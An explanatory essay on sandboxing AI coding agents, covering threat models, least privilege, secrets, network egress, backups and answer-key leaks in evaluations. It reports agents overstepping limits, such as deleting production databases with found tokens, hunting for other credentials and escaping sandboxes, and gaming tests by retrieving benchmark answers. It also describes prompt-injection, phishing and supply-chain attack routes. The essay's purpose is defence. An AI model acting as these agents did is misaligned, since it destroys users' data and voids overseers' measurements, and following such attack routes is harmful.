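# Sandboxing code run by AI agents: what to keep outside and how much isolation is enough

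## What a sandbox does for an agent that runs code

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model run commands on a computer. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests and make changes across a whole codebase. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions the code inside it can reach. Sandboxes are much older than coding agents, but agents are hard to sandbox because they run some code less than a minute after it is written, often without a person having read it, and they need access to real systems to be useful.

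An ordinary job for a company's coding agent is to clone a private repository, install the packages the project depends on, run the tests against a database, and open a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code). Every step needs access to something, and it is difficult to grant that access without also granting much more.

### One tool call, there and back

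A language model cannot run anything by itself. As Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent*, their account of how OpenAI runs agents on its own servers, the model only proposes a command, and some other program has to carry it out. That program is the agent loop. It sends context to the model, receives the model's tool calls and has them carried out. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the company's agent, at the moment it needs the project's packages, the sequence runs like this:

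1. The agent loop sends the model a prompt that holds the engineer's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools. One of the tools is a shell tool, whose definition has fields for a command, a working directory and a time limit.
2. The model's output contains a tool call: the name of the shell tool, the command `npm install` and the directory of the cloned repository.
3. The agent loop starts a shell and passes the command to it. The installer downloads packages, writes them to disk and may run scripts that came with them.
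4. The agent loop collects whatever the command printed and appends it to the prompt, under the same identifier as the call.
5. The agent loop sends the longer prompt to the model. The new output is either another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats, or a closing message to the engineer.

In Bolin's own, milder example, the tool call asks for the text of a README file. The call follows the same path, and whatever the command prints goes back into the model's next prompt. If somebody has planted instructions in the README, the model may follow them in its next command as if the user had given them. This is called prompt injection.

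A sandbox restricts the shell that the loop starts, but it does not automatically restrict anything else. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside services to an agent, have to enforce their own limits. So a team that has switched the sandbox on may still have a database tool running outside it with full access.

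The agent's loop can run inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes both arrangements in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork at first ran the loop and the code together in a virtual machine, and the whole product froze when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop out and left the code in. It judged the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still limits what the code can touch. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is weaker here because a process outside its sandbox determines whether the sandbox applies to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without it.

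### What the command can reach with no sandbox

Without a sandbox, a coding agent's shell runs under the engineer's user account. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* starts from the fact that coding agents run their tools with the same permissions as the user. The kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces the separation between programs, checks which user a process belongs to, but not whether the engineer typed the command or a model produced it.

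On the engineer's laptop, `npm install` can therefore reach every file in her home directory, including projects unrelated to the task. Those files include her secrets, meaning any passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever holds them access to something. NVIDIA lists the usual places as the `~/.ssh` folder, which holds keys for logging in to other machines, and `.env` files, which contain API tokens and are often in the project folder itself. With these secrets, the command can act in her name on accounts such as her code host and cloud provider. It can also connect to the public internet and any internal services available to the laptop. Because it can write files as well, it could add code to her shell's startup file that would run long after the agent has finished.

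An agent can do harm through this access without an attacker being involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. In a case adapted from the same log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to finish the job. The log does not show how often such incidents happen.

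The risk is greater when an attacker is involved. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step asked Claude Code to send the contents of the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. It did so in 24 of 25 runs. Simon Willison, an independent commentator on software and AI, also distinguishes damaging accidents from prompt injection, and worries more about prompt injection.

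### Two questions: reach and escape

To judge a sandbox, we need to ask both what the code can reach while it stays inside and whether it can get out. Most mistakes in this area come from answering one of these questions and assuming the other is answered too. Reach is everything the code can use without escaping. An escape happens when code inside the sandbox gains access that the sandbox is meant to deny.

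Suppose a company runs its agent in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel and is about as strong a boundary as an ordinary computer can provide. Assume, generously, that nobody can break out of it. The agent has to clone a private repository, so an engineer mounts her SSH key into the virtual machine, making the key file on her computer visible inside it. The key opens every repository she can write to. One of the packages the agent installs contains a malicious script that reads the key and sends it to an outside server. The script's author then uses the key from his own computer.

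The code did not escape the virtual machine, which worked as its makers promise, but the company has still lost control of every repository the engineer could write to. A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented this. The engineer could have prevented it by keeping the key on the host (the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs) and letting a service there add it to approved requests. She could instead have restricted egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, to an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with all others refused).

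The allowlist is the less reliable of the two, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and, without breaking out of the virtual machine, uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The allowlist had to permit that service for the product to work.

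Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that limits on file access and limits on network access each do little without the other. A compromised agent with open network access can send out any key it can read. If its file access is unrestricted instead, it can tamper with the system until it escapes the sandbox, which also gives it network access. The harm from an escape also depends on what the code can reach afterward. Code that escapes onto an empty, disposable server gains much less than code that escapes onto the engineer's laptop.

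*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes two goals that people tend to confuse when sandboxing agents. Complete isolation prevents any flow of information or control between parties. Confinement lets a borrowed program work on data but prevents the program from releasing it. A completely isolated coding agent would be safe but useless, since it has to move information across the boundary to clone a repository or open a pull request. The company wants something much closer to confinement, which is harder to achieve because data could leak through any permitted flow.

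### Why contain the agent when a person could approve each step

The alternative is to let the agent work on the engineer's machine and ask her before it does anything risky. When Claude Code launched, it could read freely but asked before any write, shell command or network access. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users had approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and that within weeks they had developed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

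That approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. An experiment in the August post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

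Readers have reason to discount this study somewhat, because Anthropic ran it in support of a feature that replaces the prompts, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. Engineers guarding their own production systems may well do better, but they would have to do much better before anyone could treat the prompt as a boundary.

Even an engineer who paid full attention while approving each step of the company's job could still not know what the install scripts did. The engineer approves the text `npm install`, but the command runs whatever the packages contain. NVIDIA points out that, in general, a control inside the agent program can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor or control any further processes the command launches. Limits that the operating system enforces cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

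Sandboxing also makes most permission prompts unnecessary. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default, so the agent has to ask only when a command would exceed those limits. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that permission prompts fell by 84% after it added this operating-system sandbox. The figure comes from its October 2025 announcement, which attributes it to internal usage, so it describes Anthropic's own staff. It measures the drop in interruptions and doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

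Fewer interruptions still improve security somewhat, because people switch off controls that annoy them. According to Anthropic's August post, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

A second model can take over approvals from the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model judges each action before it runs. In the tester study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic had earlier measured a 17% miss rate on a small set of 52 real overeager actions. That is a good deal better than tired humans, but when the classifier misses a command, the command runs with whatever access it has. In the phishing exercise, there was nothing unusual to catch because the instruction came from the user. Making the credentials file inaccessible or blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the attack. Anthropic describes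 auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

However, a sandbox does not block harmful actions that the agent has permission to take. If the company's agent is allowed to delete remote branches, it can delete the wrong one, and only a narrower permission or a reviewer can prevent that.

### Least privilege and work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper has a principle for each half of the problem. The principle for reach is least privilege. Every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they add that it leaves fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused. For the company's agent, least privilege means read access to one repository instead of the engineer's key, a test database instead of production, and the right to open a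 pull request but not to merge it. The company can set these limits without predicting whether the next problem will be an agent's mistake or a hostile package.

Whether a sandbox is strong enough to prevent escape depends on the attacker. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls this principle work factor: "Compare the cost of circumventing the mechanism with the resources of a potential ..." Its example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That may be adequate against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would find the password in less than half a second.

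Saltzer and Schroeder did not include work factor among their eight design principles, but listed it separately as one of two ideas from physical security that apply "only imperfectly to computer systems". One can calculate the work needed to guess a password by counting the possible passwords. Many computer protections allow no such calculation, because trying every possibility would never defeat them. An attacker must wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in how someone built the mechanism, and nobody can reliably estimate how long such a search will take. Sandboxes are mostly of this kind, so a team can use work factor to choose a level of isolation, but must rely on judgment and past experience rather than a calculated number.

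According to a footnote in the same paper, mechanisms that prevent mistakes are often essential, but they have little value as protection against attack if a person can deliberately bypass them. An instruction in the agent's prompt to leave the production database alone is one such mechanism. It may well prevent some accidents, but it does nothing to stop a package script, which never reads the prompt.

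## Writing down what the sandbox must withstand

To apply the work-factor principle, a team must know whose resources to compare with the effort of getting through the sandbox. It can find out by writing a threat model, a list of what could cause harm and how. For code run by an agent, the list should record the skill each source of harm needs, the access it starts with, and what it would do first. The skill determines how strong the boundary has to be. The starting access and first move show which files, secrets and connections the company should put out of reach.

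### The company's job in detail

Suppose the company sells billing software. A customer writes in its issue tracker that invoices dated 29 February show the wrong total, and an engineer asks the agent to fix the bug. Each step of the job uses wider access than the step requires:

- To clone the private repository, the agent uses the engineer's SSH key, which can also write to every other repository she works on.
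- To install packages, it connects to a public package registry and runs whatever install scripts the packages contain.
- To run the tests, it needs the password to a test database that the whole team shares. The password is in the project's `.env` file, next to a password for the production database that someone added during an outage and never removed.
- To open the pull request, it uses a token for the code host that would also let it merge.

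The agent runs in the engineer's account on her laptop, which also holds her cloud credentials, and she has not set up a sandbox. Running an agent without one is probably common. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's professional and university circles, so the figure is anecdotal, as the paper acknowledges.

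### Six sources of harm

A simple mistake by the model can cause harm. Anthropic describes the typical honest mistake as an agent misjudging how far an action reaches, for instance by assuming a shared resource is only for testing. The company's agent could easily do this with the test database, dropping every table to get a clean run and destroying data that other engineers were using. This would take no skill, because the agent already has the password.

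A user can also cause harm by being careless or deceived. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic that ended with Claude sending out cloud credentials, the deception required only an ordinary email asking a colleague to run something, with a prompt ready to paste. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Once a user had supplied the prompt, Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. This result does not measure how often employees fall for such emails, because the exercise describes only one who did.

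After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, so the same phishing prompt could also act as a prompt injection. The team then tagged the thread with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

An attacker who uses prompt injection does not need to reach the engineer. He only has to put text where the agent will read it, and any customer can do that by commenting on the issue. The model will usually ignore the text. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, in one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A hundred strange comments on one issue would probably attract attention, but an attacker can rehearse on his own account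 with the same model before posting anything, so the higher figure is the better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

A malicious package can do harm without influencing the model. Its install script runs in the engineer's account as soon as the agent installs it, and can read her keys. The package can also influence what the model does. In April 2026 NVIDIA described a vulnerability in Codex that let a malicious dependency plant instructions in `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance about a project. NVIDIA concedes that an attacker in this position can already run code. The planted instructions would also give him some influence over the agent's changes, which go into a pull request that colleagues are inclined to trust.

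The model itself belongs on the list even when nobody has misled it, because it may pursue its task in ways its operators forbade or never thought to forbid. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report*, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 cyber-test runs. Internet access was deliberately on, the developers' misuse classifiers were off, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. If the test database refuses its connection, the company's agent may find the production password in the same file and try that.

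Anthropic does not expect better models to remove this risk. More capable models misread situations less often but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal.

A specialist attacker, which may be a person, a group or an AI system, can find and exploit an isolation flaw that nobody else knows about. But if code inside the sandbox can read the engineer's key, a sensible attacker would take the key and save the flaw for a target that requires it.

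For the company's agent, as it stands before any sandboxing, the threat table looks like this:

| Source of harm | Skill it needs | Access it starts with | What it would do first | Needs a flaw in the isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | None | Everything the engineer's account can reach | Wipe the shared test database, taking it for a private copy | No |
| Careless or deceived user | None if careless; for a deceiver, enough to write a convincing email | The engineer's account, and the agent's obedience to her | Have the agent send out her cloud credentials | No |
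| Prompt injection | Enough to write text the model will follow, perhaps after many tries | A comment on the issue, or a file the agent reads | Have the agent read a secret and send it somewhere the attacker can see | No |
| Malicious package | Ordinary programming, and a way to get the package installed | Code running in the engineer's account | Collect keys from her home directory and send them out | No |
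| Model using forbidden routes | Whatever the model has | Everything the engineer's account can reach | Try the production password when the test database refuses it | Usually not |
| Specialist attacker | Ability to find unknown flaws | Any of the footholds above | Take whatever secrets are readable, then attack the isolation if they are not enough | Only if nothing easier works |

### Why ordinary operations are enough

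Code inside a sandbox can perform any operation the sandbox permits, so an attacker needs a flaw in the sandbox only to perform the operations it refuses. For almost every coding job, the sandbox has to permit reading files, sending requests and deleting data, because the agent needs to do things like clone a repository, install a package or reset a test database. The same operations are harmful when the file is an SSH key, the request goes to a stranger's server, or the data belongs to somebody else.

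Professional attackers also rely on ordinary operations. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports the same four failures whatever framework the agents used:

1. The agents had no proper access control. Several held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network.
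2. Their tools could run arbitrary code. Some teams had a second model review each command, but such reviewers tend to accept `npm install` and `pytest` because developers run them constantly. With input that an attacker controls, either command can run anything.
3. Nothing limited outgoing connections. Where a team had set strict limits, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.
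4. Secrets were in plain text. The testers found tokens in `.env` files, command histories, git repositories and environment variables.

The techniques were often as basic as the failures. Testers claimed to be debugging or to be administrators, and the agents regularly complied. Blocking the network did not always protect secrets, because testers led agents to print credentials in the chat window by gradually escalating their requests.

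None of these failures is a flaw in the isolation. But testers who find a password in a text file have little reason to attack the sandbox, so the findings show which routes were easiest and leave open whether the sandboxes would have held against someone who had to break them. The post also does not report how many agents the team tested or how many had each failure.

The company's agent plainly has the last three failures. It also has the first, even though only the engineer gives it tasks, because a customer's comment on the issue enters the model's prompt much as a chat message would. The company has in effect let strangers talk to an agent that holds the engineer's credentials.

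### Where "non-expert" ends

The skill column needs a scale, because readers will interpret "some skill" differently. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could prevent the theft of their models, provides one. It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and consulted them on how likely one operation in each category would be to succeed with each kind of attack, assuming the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. Three kinds of attack matter most here, including the use of a zero-day, a flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet identified or fixed.

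| Category | Roughly comparable to | Social engineering | Using exposed credentials | Finding and using a zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 40–60% | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 60–80% | 40–60% | 20–40% |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Over 80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
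| OC4 | 100 specialists from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

These are rough expert judgments, and RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, but they are still useful for deciding who counts as a "non-expert". An amateur has a fair chance of tricking someone or using a password left in the open, but little chance of finding a new flaw. The odds of finding one rise most sharply between OC2 and OC3, so "non-expert" is best defined as OC2 and below. That covers everyone up to a single capable person who works on the attack for a few weeks.

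The line between OC2 and OC3 is imprecise. A 20–40% chance at OC2 is far from zero, although it refers to any useful flaw in an average company's systems, and flaws in a well-tested virtual machine are probably harder to find. OC3 also includes disgruntled employees who may have almost no technical skill, because RAND judges that defending against insiders takes a comparable investment. The company's table avoids the problem by recording skill and access separately.

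Non-experts can also use flaws that other people have found. RAND gives even OC1 a 40–60% chance of exploiting a flaw if a patch exists but the target hasn't installed it. As long as the company keeps its isolation software up to date, it can treat an attack on the isolation as specialist work. Otherwise, a non-expert may be able to break it with a published exploit.

It is harder to say which attackers could use malicious packages, because two RAND studies rate them differently. In 2024 RAND gave OC1 at most a 20% chance of succeeding through code that the target builds into its own software, and OC2 a 20–40% chance, which suggests that the attack takes specialist skill. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the same framework to the theft of AI research ideas. Its experts judged software supply-chain attacks feasible at every level,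 including OC1, and said the same of exposed credentials, misconfiguration and social engineering.

The two studies covered different targets, so the change does not prove that these attacks became easier. The higher rating is safer for the company to use. RAND's scores describe one attacker targeting one chosen victim, whereas someone who publishes a malicious package can wait for anybody to install it. Malicious packages therefore belong on the non-expert side of the line.

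The company's own model has no fixed place on the scale. RAND warned that its scores described what was feasible at the time and might change substantially. Some AI systems can now do a specialist's work, as OpenAI's agents did when they chained several flaws to leave a test sandbox and break into Hugging Face. The engineer's bug fix gives a model much less reason to attempt anything similar, but its skill will still change whenever the company adopts a new model, so someone should review that row of the table each time. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and now says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

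### Stating what the table leaves out

A threat model should also state what the team trusts and what it has decided not to defend against, so that later readers can tell a decision from an oversight. Wang and Zheng (2026) do this in *Sandlock* for a sandbox designed for developers' own machines. They assume that an attacker may influence the code inside. They trust the host's kernel, the program that supervises the sandbox, and the software that runs the agent. They exclude flaws in the kernel, side channels (leaks through indirect effects such as timing), attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources.

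Excluding kernel flaws is reasonable for a sandbox that relies on the host's kernel to enforce its rules. But the exclusion covers published flaws as well as unknown ones, and an amateur could exploit a published flaw on a laptop that has missed its updates.

Prasakis takes a stricter position with SideKernel, which runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Its threat model treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of why it turned hostile. Prasakis is right that the sandbox's own rules don't depend on which of the six sources of harm is responsible, because least privilege works whatever the cause. A team can apply it without believing that agents are adversaries.

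The reasons still matter when the company decides what else to spend money on. A separate test database for each run would prevent the accidental wipe but not the phishing email.

Prasakis also distinguishes between harm to the host, theft of data inside the sandbox, and harm to outsiders. The company's table covers the first two but omits harm to outsiders, which is easy to forget because the company does not bear it directly. A hijacked agent could use the laptop's connection to attack somebody else, so the prompt-injection row should include such attacks. Below the table, the company could write that it trusts the agent loop, trusts the laptop's kernel as long as updates are current, and has not yet decided whether to defend against an unknown kernel flaw.

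## Deciding which resources stay outside

Many of the first moves in the company's threat table depend on something the agent never needed for its job, such as the engineer's cloud credentials or the production password. Removing the agent's access to these takes little effort, and it helps whether the trouble starts with a mistake, a phishing email or a hostile package. Before choosing how strong its sandbox should be, a team should therefore list everything the agent can currently access and decide whether each item belongs inside or outside the sandbox.

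### Three questions and four groups

The team asks the same questions about each resource:

1. Does the task need it at all?
2. If it does, would a copy do, or a narrower version that gives less access?
3. What would the company lose if someone published it, altered it or deleted it?

The answers put the resource in one of four groups:

- Absent: nothing in the sandbox can read it or reach it.
- Copied in: the sandbox holds a disposable duplicate, and the original stays elsewhere.
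- Reachable through a service outside: code in the sandbox can ask for particular operations, but the resource itself never enters.
- Placed inside: the code holds the real thing and can do anything with it.

Anything the task doesn't need should be absent, even if it looks harmless. For everything else the third question matters most, because the groups protect against different losses. Copying protects the original from alteration and deletion but doesn't prevent publication, since a copy of a customer list is as useful to a thief as the original. A service outside the sandbox can keep a password from leaking, but the code can still misuse the access the password gives. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) makes this point about proxies that add secrets to outgoing requests. Generated code can't steal the secret, but it can make unexpected calls while it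 runs. The service therefore has to limit the operations as well as hide the password.

It makes sense to put something inside the sandbox only if the company could tolerate losing it in all three ways. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a setup with two keys. The developer's application key, which can start agent sessions and run the model, stays outside. The program that runs commands in the sandbox gets a different key that can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service. OpenAI warns that generated code can read this second key, but accepts the exposure because the key authorises nothing else.

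The second question applies to tools as much as to passwords. Ubl and Arora describe a support agent helping one customer. They argue that it should have a tool that looks up that customer's data, not one that takes a customer number, because an injected prompt could change the number. By the same reasoning, the company's agent should have a tool that opens a pull request in the billing repository, with no field for the repository's name.

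Starting from an empty sandbox and adding things is safer than starting from the engineer's laptop and removing them, because removal requires remembering every secret on the machine. Whoever left the production password in the company's `.env` file could easily forget it again when listing files to hide.

### Keys and the home directory

A coding task needs the project folder and very little else from the engineer's home directory, so the rest should stay outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork works roughly this way. According to Anthropic, its virtual machine can access nothing on the host except the folder the user selected and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine gets a session token with reduced permissions, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

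Claude Code's sandbox is looser because it lets commands read files by default. Unless someone adds a rule, a package script can read the engineer's SSH key, and only the network limit prevents the script from sending it out. That limit must allow some connections for the agent to download anything, so the company should also block access to the key.

Keys that work until someone revokes them deserve the most care, because a thief can use one months later from anywhere. They also get into sandboxes indirectly. OpenAI advises developers to keep keys out of source code, logs and images (the templates from which new sandboxes start). It adds that a secrets manager, a service for storing passwords safely, is not enough by itself. Generated code can still read a key that the team stores there and then injects into the sandbox. When the code has to use a key, a credential broker outside the sandbox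 can add it to approved requests.

A repository's history is another indirect route to secrets. Deleting a password from a file doesn't remove it from earlier versions, which an ordinary clone includes. For most bug fixes, the company can clone only the latest version.

### Cloud metadata and the container manager's socket

Two resources give away a great deal of access without looking like secrets.

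Suppose the company moves the job from the laptop to a rented cloud server. Cloud providers run a metadata service, a local network address where programs on a server can look up its configuration. If the company has given the server a role, meaning a set of permissions in its cloud account, programs can usually get temporary credentials for that role from the same address. This lets ordinary software work without stored passwords, but it also lets code in a sandbox with no key files get working cloud credentials with a single request. The coding job needs neither the configuration nor the credentials, so the company should both block the address and run the sandbox on a server with no role. Then there are no role credentials to obtain even if somebody later breaks the network rule.

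The control socket looks like an ordinary file, and programs use it to send commands to the container manager, the program (often Docker) that starts and stops containers on a host. A container is a program that has its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel. The manager usually has full administrative rights over the host, and it will start a new container with any of the host's folders visible inside. Code that can write to the socket therefore controls the host, even without a flaw in the isolation.

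Teams most often share the socket with a sandbox because their tests start a database in a container. The company can avoid sharing it by installing the database in the sandbox and having the tests start it as an ordinary process. If a project has to launch containers, the sandbox can be a virtual machine with its own container manager.

### Production data and backups

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some of the rental firms could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars. The case is unusually well documented because PocketOS's founder and its cloud provider, Railway, both gave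 public accounts that agree on how it happened.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, and ran into a problem with credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an API token in a file on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Railway's API treated the request like one from any deployment script and carried it out immediately. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, had meant the token for a limited function, but it gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

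A sandbox holding only the staging project's files would have prevented the deletion, because without the token the agent would have been stuck on its credentials problem and would have had to stop or ask. A token limited to the staging environment, which Railway offers, should also have prevented it, because Railway would have refused the request. A stronger boundary around the same files would not have helped, since the agent never needed to break out. An egress allowlist might not have helped either, because if the staging work needed Railway's API, the list would have had to permit the address that received the deletion request.

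The PocketOS case shows why the third question has to be about what a token can actually do. The founder thought the token's permissions were limited, and a list of resources written from memory would have repeated that mistake. The company should check each token's permissions with the service that issued it.

PocketOS did get its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. He had previously believed that the backups were deleted along with the volume that held them, and that the newest usable one was months old. Railway says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard, but that it held separate disaster backups at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to deletions through its API. A delay like this makes a mistaken deletion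 recoverable, but PocketOS's customers would still have faced disruption that day.

Backups need to be stored separately from the data they protect. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club courses, learned this in February 2026 and described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure using a state file that records what exists. His new laptop didn't have that file, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. Grigorev asked Claude to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from his old computer. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one describing the live system, and then told Terraform to destroy everything the file listed. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon found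 a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the database from it a day later.

Grigorev's agent needed permission to create and delete infrastructure, so he could not withhold credentials entirely. But he could have put the new site in a separate cloud account and given the agent credentials for that account only. The same command could not then have touched the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the platform's, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

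He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and restores one every night to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that someone could switch it off from the command line. An agent with broad credentials for the same account could do that too. It is better if no credential the agent can use gives it any control over the backups.

For testing, a copy is nearly always enough. Replit, a service that builds software from a user's prompts, was using one database for preview, testing and production when its agent deleted a user's live data in July 2025, as Heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. The company in the running example should also create a new test database for each run and fill it with invented invoices, including one dated 29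 February. The customer's real invoice is certain to reproduce the bug, but if it were copied in, a leak from the sandbox could expose that customer's billing data.

### The sandbox's own policy and logs

A list of permitted addresses offers no protection if code in the sandbox can edit it. It is easier to overlook that a rule can also depend on the sandbox's own kernel. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic enforces two of them from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full administrative rights inside. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic deliberately keeps them minimal because the outer layers provide the rest of the isolation. A team should know which side of the sandbox boundary enforces each rule it relies on.

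The repository is also a poor place for settings that control the agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file in a repository with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait for the answer. The company should go further and keep its sandbox policy out of any repository the agent can edit, so that one run can't loosen the limits for the next.

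Logs should leave the sandbox as the code produces them and go to a store where the sandbox can add entries but cannot change or delete them. This helps protect against deliberate tampering, and it preserves the record of what went wrong when the team deletes a disposable sandbox and its files. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes such an arrangement in Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, where the session is an append-only log.

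A virtual machine hides its contents from the host's security software, so a team has to plan how to monitor what happens inside. When companies were considering Cowork, their security staff asked why their tools could not monitor activity inside it. So far, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

### Answer keys and scoring code

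Teams also use sandboxes to evaluate agents. An evaluation gives the agent a set of problems and scores the results automatically, so the team also has to decide whether to keep the answers and the scoring program outside the sandbox. If the agent can reach either one, the score no longer measures how well it solves the problems.

The Claude model that searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test did this. Anthropic has also seen a model work out, unprompted, which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Encrypting a file offers little protection when the agent can also get what it needs to decrypt it.

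These leaks are easy to create by accident. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the transcripts of its own evaluations and discovered that agents had found the solution to one hacking challenge in a configuration file left accessible to them. CAISI had also allowed internet access so that agents could install packages, as the company must. OpenAI's o3 model used that access to download a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the bug fix.

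CAISI found only a handful of successful cases, including two by o3 among 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. Newer models seem to look up answers far more often. Naman Jain of Cursor had an agent audit results on SWE-bench Pro, a similar set, and it judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes rather than working them out. With the history sealed and internet access restricted, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

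The two studies used different benchmarks and methods, so they do not establish a trend. Jain's figures also show that a model may look up an answer it could have worked out itself. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 of Opus's 87 percentage points, but its score dropped by only 14 points. Opus could apparently solve most of those problems unaided, and looked up the answers because they were available.

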